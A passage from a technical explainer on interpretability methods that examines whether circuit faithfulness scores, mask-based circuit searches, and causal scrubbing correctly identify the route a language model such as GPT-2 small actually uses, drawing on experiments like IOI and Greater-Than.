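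The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the named heads are sufficient for the last stage of the task. The test covers only that stage, because the replacement affected only the final token. The whole network ran as normal at every earlier token, including the labels where the model stores its examples. The circuit also doesn't match the model, because its margin is more than twice as large.

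### Why a score above 1 is a warning

The simplest way for a circuit to score higher than the full model is to leave out the parts that oppose the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kept heads add 3 points to the logit difference and the excluded heads subtract 1. The full model then has a logit difference of 2 and the isolated circuit has 3, for a score of 1.5. Every kept head may be doing exactly what it does in the full model. With S2 Hacking the score also exceeds 1, but a kept head behaves differently because a signal is missing. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, though a score above 1 does mean that the circuit omits something the full model uses to reach its answer.

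In Qwen3-4B, the surplus comes largely from leaving out opposing heads. When Gao and Gao removed only the heads in layers 20 to 27 that were not among the 189, the margin rose by 0.40 for the first kind of label and 0.99 for the second. Removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. They conclude that, on balance, the heads outside the 189 in these layers lower the margin.

Such heads can be useful. When Gao and Gao knocked out 24 brakes they had identified by name, the margin rose by 1.39, to about three times its normal size, but the model became biased toward whichever label came last in the prompt. The brakes normally cancel that bias. A circuit without them would score better on average but describe less accurately how the model chooses a label. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit pose the same problem, since they lower the logit difference but are still part of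 GPT-2 small's computation.

Other circuits also score above 1. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that fewer parts carry a behavior. Its circuits for subject-verb agreement had a median accuracy of 0.777, against 0.764 for the original model, and the paper attributes such gains to removing distracting pathways outside the circuit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a more extreme case with garden-path sentences, which invite a misreading that later words rule out. The circuit scored 3.48 on one type of these sentences and 0.20 on another.

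Whether an overshoot counts as a fault depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals, and they replace it with two measures. Both start from a curve of the score $f$ against the fraction $k$ of the model's edges that the circuit $C_k$ keeps:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

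The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds parts that help with the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. A score of 2.586 would raise the CPR but count as an error of 1.586 in the CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend the CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including cases where the model behaves badly. To do this, a method has to look for harmful parts as well as helpful ones. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) does so by selecting edges by the size of their effect, whether positive or negative, and warns that a faithful circuit can still lack important parts that inhibit performance.

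Replacement signals can also inflate a score by carrying the answer into the circuit. In an early version of the in-context learning experiment, Gao and Gao took the replacement signals from the next prompt in their dataset, which often had the same sentences in the same pattern and differed only in its pair of made-up labels. The 79-head circuit then appeared to beat the full model by 0.49 on labels like "foo" and "bar", but it fell short by 0.28 when the replacements were properly matched.

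Some evidence suggests that the signals inside the in-context learning circuit change as well. For one prompt, Gao and Gao recorded the residual stream at the final token with and without the unnamed heads. By layer 34, the two recordings differed by 17% of the stream's size. One prompt is weak evidence, and a difference of that size doesn't show whether the route has changed in a way that matters.

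Their experiment with meaningful labels is more informative. They used labels that name the two kinds of sentence, such as "animal" and "food", then swapped them in the examples so that "food" followed the animal sentences. This let them separate the examples' contribution to the margin from that of the words' meanings. In the full Qwen3-4B, the examples contribute 2.87 and the meanings 2.52. When the labels are swapped, the two contributions oppose each other, leaving a margin of 0.35 in favor of the label that matches the examples.

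With only the 189 heads, under mean ablation, the part of the margin due to the examples grows by 0.97 and the part due to the words' meaning by 2.8. With the natural labels, both parts favor the right answer, so the circuit looks better than the full model. With the exchanged labels, these figures imply an average margin of about −1.5, so the isolated circuit would tend to follow the words' meaning, while the full model narrowly follows the examples.

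## Can the search for a circuit create a route the model does not use?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, tracing it back from the output one group of heads at a time. Newer methods automate the search, and some choose which parts to keep by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. Experiments on untrained networks prove that such a search can build a working circuit out of parts that the full model never combines in that way. It is harder to tell whether this has happened in trained language models, but it seems likely for one three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small.

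### How a search learns a mask

A mask is a set of on/off switches, one for each edge or weight of a network. The search leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the switches, until the parts still switched on perform the task. Gradient descent works by small changes, so each switch needs an adjustable number behind it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used a method called DiscoGP, which gives each edge $e$ a number $l_e$ and turns it into a score:

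$$s_e = \sigma\left(\frac{l_e + \text{noise}}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets how sharply it does so. The edge is on if $s_e$ exceeds 0.5. The random noise makes undecided edges flip on and off during the search, which tries them both ways. The search then minimizes a sum of three terms:

$$\text{loss} = \text{fidelity} + a \cdot \text{sparsity} + b \cdot \text{completeness}$$

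The constants $a$ and $b$ weight the last two terms. The fidelity term rewards right answers from the kept edges. The sparsity term penalizes keeping many edges, and the completeness term rewards masks whose discarded edges fail at the task on their own. None of the terms measures how the full model uses an edge.

Choosing a mask is a restricted kind of training in which every edge either keeps its value or becomes zero. Even so, there are more than $10^{1,900}$ ways to keep 1,000 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and the search succeeds if it finds any that reproduces the model's behavior.

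### Masks that make untrained networks work

Masks can build a computation even in an untrained network. Such a network recognizes handwritten digits about 10% of the time, which is chance. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) raised this to 80% by deleting weights. They trained a copy of the network, noted which weights ended up large without changing sign, and kept only those weights in the untrained original, at their random starting values. When they replaced the kept values with constants of the same sign, accuracy rose to 86%. The same method reached 41% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photos in ten classes.

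These masks carried some information from training because they were derived from the trained copy. But Zhou and colleagues also optimized masks directly, without training the weights, and reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues improved the search and found a subnetwork of a large network with random weights that matched a smaller, fully trained network on ImageNet, a standard test of photo recognition.

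Their explanation is a counting argument. If each of $S$ subnetworks has a tiny probability $q$ of happening to resemble a good network, the chance that none of them does is roughly $(1-q)^S$. If $q$ is one in a billion and $S$ is ten billion, that chance is about 0.00005. This is only a heuristic because subnetworks overlap, but in 2020 Malach and colleagues proved that a large enough random network very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network with bounded weights.

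An untrained network has no route for recognizing photos, so the mask must have created the one that these subnetworks use. A circuit search has fewer choices, because it switches thousands of edges between whole heads and MLP layers instead of millions of single weights. But those heads can already copy names and detect repeats, and the IOI task only requires preferring one name to another, which random guessing gets right half the time.

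### The same search on a random network

These results suggest running the search on an untrained copy of the model as a control. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) did this for networks that pick the odd one out of four images or sentences. In one task, three of the images show a shape that is both inside another shape and touching it. The paper tested whether separate parts of the network judge "inside" and "touching".

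In one study, researchers learned a mask over a network's weights that left a subnetwork able to judge "inside" but not "touching". They then removed that subnetwork from the full network. If the full network used it to judge "inside", removing it should damage that ability and leave the ability to judge "touching" mostly intact.

On untrained networks, the same search with the same settings also found subnetworks that could make one judgment and not the other. Only the removal test gave different results for trained and untrained networks. Removing the subnetwork from an untrained image network left the network at chance on everything. In an untrained BERT-Small, a small language model, removal often damaged the other judgment and left the target judgment working, the opposite of what should happen if the model used the subnetwork for the target judgment. So the effect of removing a subnetwork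 could be evidence that the trained network used it, but the subnetwork's success in isolation was not.

The control also weakened some findings on trained networks. Three of the main result patterns did not differ significantly from those of random networks, including the one for counting shapes in a model trained on number and contact.

### Many edge sets for one task

Chen and colleagues set out to find circuits that differ as much as possible while performing the same task. After one search, they ran another with an added penalty for reusing edges:

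$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in F} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model and $F$ is the set of previously found edges. Each result was tested under zero ablation.

The earlier toy network with the parts R and K shows how such a penalty could go wrong. R produces the whole output, and K fires only if something removes R's signal. If the first search finds the path through R, the penalty pushes the next search toward the path through K. Under zero ablation, that path outputs 0 and 2 where the network outputs 0 and 1, so it passes a test based only on which input gives the larger output. The search would report two perfect circuits that share no edges, although the intact network uses only one of them.

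In GPT-2 small, the search found two edge sets that each got 100% of the IOI prompts right. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Of the heads and MLP layers in either set, 64.2% were in both, so the sets differed more in their connections than in their components. On eight other test sets, mostly about grammar, pairs of edge sets overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0% and scored at least 91.3%.

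Repeating the IOI search 20 times with the penalty gave sets of edges that averaged 99.6% accuracy, but all 20 sets shared only 11 edges. Together they covered 7,382 edges, more than a fifth of the edges in the model.

Chen and colleagues did not run the search on an untrained GPT-2. Their "Random Init" condition changes only the starting values of the mask and uses the same trained model. They also kept only prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly, so they couldn't test whether the edge sets reproduce the model's mistakes. The published IOI circuit mostly fails to reproduce those mistakes.

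### A circuit with three edges

The 11 shared edges alone still gave the right answer on over 90% of the prompts. Chen and colleagues searched the subsets of these edges for the smallest one that worked and found a chain of three edges, which runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This chain produces the right name 86.7% of the time.

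Head 10.7 is a surprising find there because it is one of the negative name movers, so in the full model it makes the right answer less likely.

The wiring suggests how it produces the right answer in isolation. Only the value input, which determines what the head copies, is connected. The queries and keys receive nothing that varies between tokens, so the head scores every token the same and attends to all of them equally. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once. A head that lowers the logit of every name it attends to will therefore lower "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" higher.

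This is inferred from the wiring, not measured. If it is correct, zero ablation has turned a head that opposes the right answer into one that produces it. The head does so with a crude count of names, which needs none of the steps in the published circuit.

The full model barely relies on the chain. Cutting any one of the three edges in the otherwise intact model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting two or three lowered it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single cut already breaks the chain, so the additional cuts must disturb something else, and it isn't clear what.

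The edge sets from the search depend on the chain much more. Removing the chain's three edges lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. So although the sets look almost unrelated when compared edge by edge, much of their success depends on the same three edges.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that none of the three edges is necessary. When they banned all three, the search found no circuit above 80% on the mixed prompts, but it succeeded once they split the prompts by the order of the names. That split makes the task easier. If every prompt has the form "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, and a circuit can get it right without detecting that a name is repeated. The circuits found after the split may only be picking the name in a fixed position.

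### Do the circuits coexist in the model?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits coexist in the full model as several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. They distinguish these mechanisms from backup heads, which take over only when other components are missing. Alternatively, the search may have assembled at least some of these routes, which would then work only because zero ablation turned off the rest of the model.

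Every edge in a running model carries some signal, so activity alone isn't evidence that the two routes coexist. Removing edges gives better evidence. The rest of the model got only 46.2% of the prompts right without the first edge set and 45.8% without the second, so the model seems to need both.

But this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each set supports the task independently. Removing the first set leaves 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model fails. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or the remaining edges interfere. The failure is also harder to interpret because the completeness term trains the mask to make the rest of the model fail. A search could satisfy that term by picking edges whose removal damages the model generally.

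The search's settings also affect how many different circuits it finds. Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI search with three other methods. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients, picked different edges when only the names in the prompts changed. Edge Pruning also learns a mask. ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, works backward through the model and deletes edges that make little difference.

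| Search on the IOI task | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, rewarded for the right name | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning, rewarded for matching all of the model's predictions | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| ACDC, removed edges carry zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC, removed edges carry signals from another prompt | 174 | 608 | 29% |

Separate runs agree much more when the target is stricter or the replacement signals are more natural, as we would expect if loose criteria let the search settle on arbitrary routes. For the Edge Pruning result, Chen and colleagues instead suggest that matching all of the predictions forces the search to keep edges that have nothing to do with the task. We can't tell from the overlap figures which explanation is right.

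They also offer a theorem that treats each part's effect on the output as a separate contribution and counts the possible sums. If there are more subsets of parts than distinguishable outputs, two different subsets must give nearly the same output. The theorem closely resembles the counting argument for random networks, and it also does not show which subset the full model uses. It assumes that the subsets' outputs stay close to the full model's. The guarantee is weak in practice because the proof counts one contribution per head or MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, so the proof can cover at most about 150 output values across all prompts, and a test on a few hundred prompts already needs more.

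### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues this from 75 circuits found in five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, added a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times for each model and condition.

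The circuits for different token-frequency bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only for one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared across most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands indicated that the model represents rare and common tokens interchangeably in this task. The circuits plausibly differ because many edges are redundant, and small differences in the data decide which ones a pruning method keeps.

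The tests can detect a real difference. In small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt, the tests correctly separated the circuits for the two rules. They do not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a single head.

How strictly a circuit's connections are limited can also affect its accuracy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's parts, including those the search rejected, raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

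The 11 shared edges in the IOI experiment are consistent with a common core surrounded by interchangeable extras. But circuits can all use the same route even if the full model uses a different one. If counting names through head 10.7 is the easiest solution to build under zero ablation, 20 searches could all find it. ACDC is probably less prone to this than a learned mask, since it starts from the working model and deletes the parts that make little difference.

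### Counting every circuit in a small network

Searches that don't use optimization can also find multiple circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate circuit. One of these networks computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and only 18 connections, but it contains 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted.

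The researchers then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, and more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

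As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. This effect might limit the problem in language models, since they learn many tasks, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check. A somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

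Many of these circuits overlap, and some may describe the same computation with more or fewer idle parts. But their interpretations include incompatible algorithms, so they can't all describe what the network does. Many candidate circuits can therefore reproduce the behavior in isolation, even when the search uses no optimizer that could create a new route.

### What would tell the explanations apart

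The IOI result lacks a control in which the same search is run on an untrained GPT-2. If that search also reached nearly 100% accuracy with about a thousand edges, the accuracy of the published edge sets would be no evidence about the trained model. If it failed, that would indicate that the search needs trained parts, but it could still be combining them in ways the full model does not.

A more demanding control would train the mask to favor the wrong name. GPT-2 small almost never prefers "John" in these prompts, so a circuit that reliably did would be a route to an answer the full model doesn't give. Such a circuit may well be easy to build, because a regular name mover that attended equally to every token would copy "John" twice as strongly as "Mary".

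To test for coexistence, one could remove the first edge set from the full model, except the 96 edges it shares with the second. If the second set is an independent mechanism, the model should still answer correctly. For the three-edge circuit, it would help to compare where head 10.7 attends in the isolated run and in the full model.

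## Do faithfulness scores favor the circuit that works as the model does?

Faithfulness scores don't reliably favor the circuit that works as the model does. The highest-scoring circuit often matches the model's answers less closely than another circuit of the same size, and changing the ablation can reverse the ranking. Because a search can find many candidate circuits for one behavior, researchers largely rely on the score to choose which one to present as the explanation.

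*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compares six search methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Only one method's circuit got a perfect faithfulness score under zero ablation, and none of its top heads belong to the published IOI circuit. The method that recovered the most published heads, two thirds of them, scored 0.217. The score clearly did not track overlap with the published circuit in this comparison, though these are single runs and the published circuit may not be the model's whole route.

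### One circuit, many scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the details of the test. For the IOI circuit, ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts also gives a much higher score than Wang and colleagues' method of comparing the circuit's average with the full model's.

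Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, researchers who define a circuit by its edges should test it by ablating edges. The replacement value is harder to settle because it determines what the circuit has to do. Under mean ablation, the circuit only has to pick out the right name, while under zero ablation it also has to compute that a name should come next.

Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge in it carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves that signal intact and the circuit works without the edge. Zero ablation destroys the signal, so the circuit must include the edge. The model therefore has two correct circuits, one for each ablation. Conmy and colleagues had run three search methods with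 resampling but compared the results with the circuit for zero ablation, which none of the methods fully recovered. Edge-level versions of the same methods perfectly recovered the circuit for resampling.

Replacement activations can also lower a circuit's score. In a task about which sport an athlete plays, resampling always brought in activations from an athlete in a different sport. The proposed circuit then got 0% right, although guessing among the three sports would give 33%. The work that proposed the circuit aimed only to locate where the model retrieves the fact, so this result doesn't refute it. A low score may mean that the circuit is wrong or that the ablation made its task harder.

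### Two circuits of the same size

A score that depends on the ablation could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by comparing circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit keeps more of the model and will usually match it better for that reason alone. They computed two numbers for each circuit $S$. The first is a faithfulness score on one set of prompts, $V$:

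$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in V}\big[\text{KL}(p_M(x) \,\|\, p_{S,a}(x))\big]$$

Here $p_M$ is the full model's set of predicted probabilities, and $p_{S,a}$ is the isolated circuit's under ablation $a$. The second number, $Q$, is the share of separate, held-out prompts on which the isolated circuit gives the same answer as the full model, right or wrong. They always measured $Q$ under resampling, whichever ablation they used for $F$. A pair is misranked if the circuit $B$ with better held-out agreement gets the worse score:

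$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F_a(W) > F_a(B)$$

The experiment tested the score without using a search method. It started from known circuits and replaced between one edge and 75% of the edges with edges from outside the circuit. Four of the tasks came from ordinary trained models, including IOI and Greater-Than, the task of completing the second year in a span. Ten came from InterpBench, a set of small transformers built around known mechanisms. A score that ranked pairs of circuits at random would misrank about half of them.

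| Share of pairs misranked | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: published circuit and an edited one | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| IOI: two edited circuits | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than: published circuit and an edited one | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Greater-Than: two edited circuits | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| InterpBench task 93: known mechanism and an edited circuit | 1.1% | 0.0% | 71.7% |

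Of the three ablations, resampling did best overall. Mean ablation did badly and zero ablation was fine for comparisons with the published IOI circuit, but the reverse was true for Greater-Than.

The pairs misranked under zero ablation often differed widely in how well they matched the model. When both circuits were edited Greater-Than circuits, the one with the better score had 25.52 percentage points less held-out agreement on average. In InterpBench task 93, the edited circuits that wrongly scored higher than the known mechanism had an average of 61.29 points less agreement than it did. All 30 circuits with three quarters of their edges replaced scored higher than the known mechanism, even though they matched the model on only about 11% of answers, compared with 99.89% for the known mechanism. Guessing among the task's 11 options would do about as well as these edited circuits.

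KL divergence may explain part of this. It becomes very large when a circuit is confidently wrong, so a working mechanism that makes confident errors under zero ablation could score below a broken circuit that spreads its probability across many answers. But replacing KL with the logit difference or a difference in probabilities didn't solve the problem. Each of the three measures misranked many pairs, often the same ones.

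### Circuits from real searches

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. On the four tasks from ordinary trained models, with resampling for both $F$ and $Q$, the score misranked 18.0% of pairs. The rate was 13.2% for Edge-SP, which learns a mask, 15.9% for edge attribution patching (EAP), 20.6% for ACDC, and 24.4% for EAP-IG, which refines EAP by averaging gradients over several steps. The overall rate rose to 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation.

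The choice of ablation determined whether ACDC's circuits scored higher than the published circuit. All 30 of its IOI circuits had worse held-out agreement than the published circuit. None of them scored higher than it under resampling, but all 30 did under mean ablation. On Greater-Than, switching from resampling to zero ablation had the same effect on all 30 of ACDC's circuits.

Most of the pairs misranked under resampling were nearly tied, so a researcher who used it would often have picked the slightly worse circuit but seldom a much worse one. The median gap in held-out agreement between misranked circuits was 0.67 points. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is two answers out of 300, since each of the 100 prompts was run with three different replacement prompts. Of the 5,316 pairs in total, 959 were misranked, and only 36 of those differed by 5 points or more.

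The larger failures come from mean and zero ablation, and they are harder to interpret. In those tests $F$ and $Q$ used different ablations, so a misranking shows that the two ablations give different results. Attributing the misranking to the score assumes that resampling is more reliable. Someone who trusted zero ablation could attribute it to $Q$ instead. InterpBench's mechanisms are known, so when a nearly random circuit scores above the known mechanism, the score is wrong. IOI and Greater-Than have no such independent check.

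In Greater-Than, $Q$ counts any later year as correct, even if the full model would choose a different one, while $F$ rewards matching the model's own predictions. $Q$ and $F$ could disagree for that reason alone. But this mismatch can't explain most of the misrankings under zero ablation, because it also exists under resampling, where the misranking rate was only 4.4%.

### Putting the model's own signals back

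Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals were causing the misrankings, since these signals change how the kept parts respond. To test this, they recorded the intact model's signals on each prompt and restored them in some of the connections that the circuits leave out. They didn't change the circuits or the other replacements.

They did this for 100 misranked pairs from the search experiment, half from ordinary trained models and half from InterpBench. Fifty of the misrankings occurred under resampling, 25 under mean ablation and 25 under zero ablation. Each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in held-out agreement (3.36 on average) and was misranked on both sets of prompts, which excluded the closest pairs and one-off misrankings.

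They grouped the excluded connections by the part that receives them to choose which signals to restore. They tried ten random selections containing about 80% of the groups, then ten each at 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Once a selection corrected the ranking, they drew the next, smaller selections from it. A correction counted only if the same selection also worked on the held-out prompts.

This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 under resampling. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough. It typically consisted of the inputs to one part of the model, over 17 connections. Signals taken from real prompts can therefore still disrupt a circuit, and a few of them can determine which of two circuits scores higher.

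The experiment changed only the replaced signals, so it is good evidence that these rankings depend on them. It is weaker evidence that restoring the signals made the score more accurate, because each pair got up to 50 attempts. If an arbitrary restoration had a one-in-ten chance of flipping a ranking, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one flip 99.5% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, and the held-out check rules out flips that depend on particular prompts. But some restorations could flip a ranking regardless of the prompts without making the score better at recognizing good circuits.

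Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would help settle this. If restoring signals reversed correct rankings just as often, the 96 reversals would show only that rankings are easy to reverse. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and didn't test whether the restored connections were special or whether fewer would have been enough. They also chose the 100 pairs because they were persistently misranked, so the 96% doesn't apply to misrankings in general.

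Restoring signals also gives the circuit help from the rest of the model. If every excluded connection carried its normal signal, every kept part would receive its normal inputs, and any circuit would match the full model perfectly. Geng and colleagues therefore present restoration as a diagnostic, not a better score.

### What held-out agreement can detect

The case against the score depends on $Q$, which also comes from isolated circuits. $Q$ can show that a circuit reproduces the model's answers poorly under resampling, but not how the circuit produces the answers it gets right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism.

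Geng and colleagues' rates leave out cases in which a circuit takes the wrong route but gives all the right answers. The toy network with the parts R and K shows how this could happen. In the intact network, R produces the output and K never fires. Suppose the network answers "yes" whenever its output is above 0.5, and the replacement signals always come from an input of 0. R alone then outputs 0 and 1 for the two inputs, and K alone outputs 0 and 2. Both give the right answers, so both have a $Q$ of 100%. If the faithfulness score favored K, Geng and colleagues would record a tie in $Q$, not a misranking.

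Some evidence suggests that $Q$ tracks the mechanism. The known InterpBench mechanisms have a $Q$ of at least 97.33%, and agreement usually falls as more of their edges are swapped out. For the IOI circuit, it drops from 99.00% to 66.16% when a fifth of the edges change. But high agreement doesn't require most of the reference circuit in InterpBench task 111, where circuits that had lost three quarters of the original edges still agreed with the model on 90.19% of answers. This may be because a few answers are very common in that task, or because the remaining edges produce most of the behavior.

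The IOI figure is also weak evidence about whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small made 225 errors on the 26,000 fresh prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, so a set of 100 prompts would contain about one. Agreement on errors can even move in the opposite direction from the faithfulness score. When they switched the published circuit from mean ablation to resampling, its score fell from 0.956 to 0.644, but the share of the model's errors it reproduced rose from 15.2% to 40.6%. Some of that gain may be accidental, because a circuit that picks the wrong one of the two names more often will also match more of the model's errors. The circuit's agreement with the model on prompts the model gets right fell to 91.2%.

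### Agreement on one prompt and on many

A circuit and a model can agree on one prompt by coincidence, just as doubling and squaring give the same result for 2 but not for 3. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses this point to explain why scores on single prompts are so erratic. In one example, a 31-edge circuit found for GPT-2 small's choice of a plural verb on one prompt had an error of 0.267, where 0 would be a perfect match. With more edges, the error rose to about 80. The small circuit may have been a poor approximation that happened to match the model's output on that prompt.

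The error was so large mostly because the score divides by the size of the model's own effect, which is almost zero on some prompts. When the researchers measured the gap between circuit and model without dividing, prompts with a small effect generally did not have large gaps. They therefore recommend averaging over prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did.

A good score on one prompt may also be a poor predictor of the score on another. On "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model gave plural verbs 0.353 more probability than singular ones, and one circuit nearly matched it at 0.336. On "The teachers the parent", the model still favored plural verbs, by 0.120, but the same circuit favored singular ones by 0.224. This doesn't prove that the circuit took the wrong route on the first prompt, because the model itself may have changed routes between the two. The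 paper finds that models use different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task.

Testing many prompts is more informative because a coincidence is less likely to repeat. But it still only compares outputs, and the paper calls matching outputs a "crude surrogate" for matching algorithms. Matching the model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient for a circuit to run the model's algorithm. For example, with the best constant replacements, K alone matches the toy network on every input.

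## Does causal scrubbing rule out a different route?

Causal scrubbing makes it harder for a circuit to pass while using a different route than the full model, but doesn't rule it out. A faithfulness score only compares outputs, however many prompts it covers. Causal scrubbing also tests claims about the information inside the circuit, by swapping activations between inputs that should be interchangeable if those claims are true. The AI safety organization Redwood Research introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). In the longer write-up, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that ordinary ablations can test which components matter, but generally not what information each one processes.

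### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is a step that a person can understand and corresponds to a part of the model. Under the hypothesis, any part of the model without a node is unimportant for the behavior.

In Redwood Research's example, a model receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or second is greater than 3. Parts A, B and C read the numbers, and D combines their outputs. The hypothesis has three nodes: A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D determines whether either check succeeded. C and the third number are unimportant. Consider four inputs:

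| Input | Numbers | A's check | B's check | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7 | yes | yes | true |
| 2 | 8, 0, 4 | yes | no | true |
| 3 | 2, 9, 1 | no | yes | true |
| 4 | 1, 2, 8 | no | no | false |

The algorithm picks a reference input, say input 2, and works backward from the output:

1. Under the hypothesis, D's output on input 2 is interchangeable with its output on any other input whose answer is "true". The algorithm draws one at random, say input 3.
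2. On input 3, A's check fails and B's succeeds. A's output can therefore come from input 3 or 4, and B's from input 1 or 3. Suppose the algorithm draws input 4 for A and input 1 for B. C's output can come from any input, say input 2.
3. Only the first number should matter to A. A therefore gets the 1 from input 4 and its other two numbers from a random input, say input 3, so it runs on 1, 9, 1. In the same way, B might run on 8, 6, 4.
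4. D combines these outputs. If the hypothesis is right, D still answers "true", which is correct for input 2.

The algorithm repeats this many times and averages the model's performance. Redwood Research reports the result as the percentage of performance recovered. The calculation is the same as for the faithfulness score, except that 0% is the model's average performance when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs.

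Suppose someone wrongly claims that A alone determines the answer. Causal scrubbing then replaces B's output with its output on a random input, so the model gets inputs 3 and 4 right only half the time. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Shuffling the answers would give 62.5%, so the false hypothesis recovers a third (12.5/37.5) of the performance.

### The case for resampling

Redwood Research chose resampling because researchers who call a part unimportant usually mean that the model doesn't need the information the part carries about the current input, though it may still need the part's typical output. Resampling replaces the part's output with its output on another input, which keeps the output's usual properties and breaks only its connection to the current input. Researchers could test the stronger claim, that the model never uses the part's output, by replacing that output with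 enormous numbers.

Redwood Research objects to zero and mean ablation because they push the model off-distribution in an arbitrary way, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model may depend on. For example, a part that outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half has a mean of 0, which it never outputs. If a backup takes over whenever the part outputs 0, replacing its output with 0 makes the part look unnecessary. Resampling sometimes replaces +1 with −1, so the backup stays off and performance drops.

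Resampling might also prevent S2 Hacking, in which the IOI circuit did too well because mean ablation hid the second "Mary". If the replacement signals came from other prompts that repeat both names, the second name could still be marked as a repeat. But this would depend on the dataset, since resampling from prompts with three different names would hide the repetition again.

### Natural values, unnatural combinations

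Resampling guarantees that each swapped value comes from a real input, but not that the values ever occur together. In the example, A ran on 1, 9, 1, which isn't one of the four inputs. Redwood Research tested several hypotheses about a small model that checks whether parentheses are balanced, and the test of the most detailed one combined values from up to 51 inputs in one run.

A variant of the earlier toy network shows how such combinations can hide the model's route. As before, R copies the input $x$, which is 0 or 1, to $r_1$ and $r_2$. There are now two correcting units, K and L:

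$$K = \text{ReLU}(x - r_1), \qquad L = \text{ReLU}(r_1 - x), \qquad y = r_2 + K - L$$

In the intact network, $r_1$ equals $x$, so K and L stay at 0 and R alone supplies the output. Now suppose someone claims that the network computes $y$ directly from $x$ and that R is unimportant. They treat K, L and the final sum as one node, so the algorithm replaces both of R's signals with values from the same random input:

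| $x$ | R's replaced signals | K | L | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

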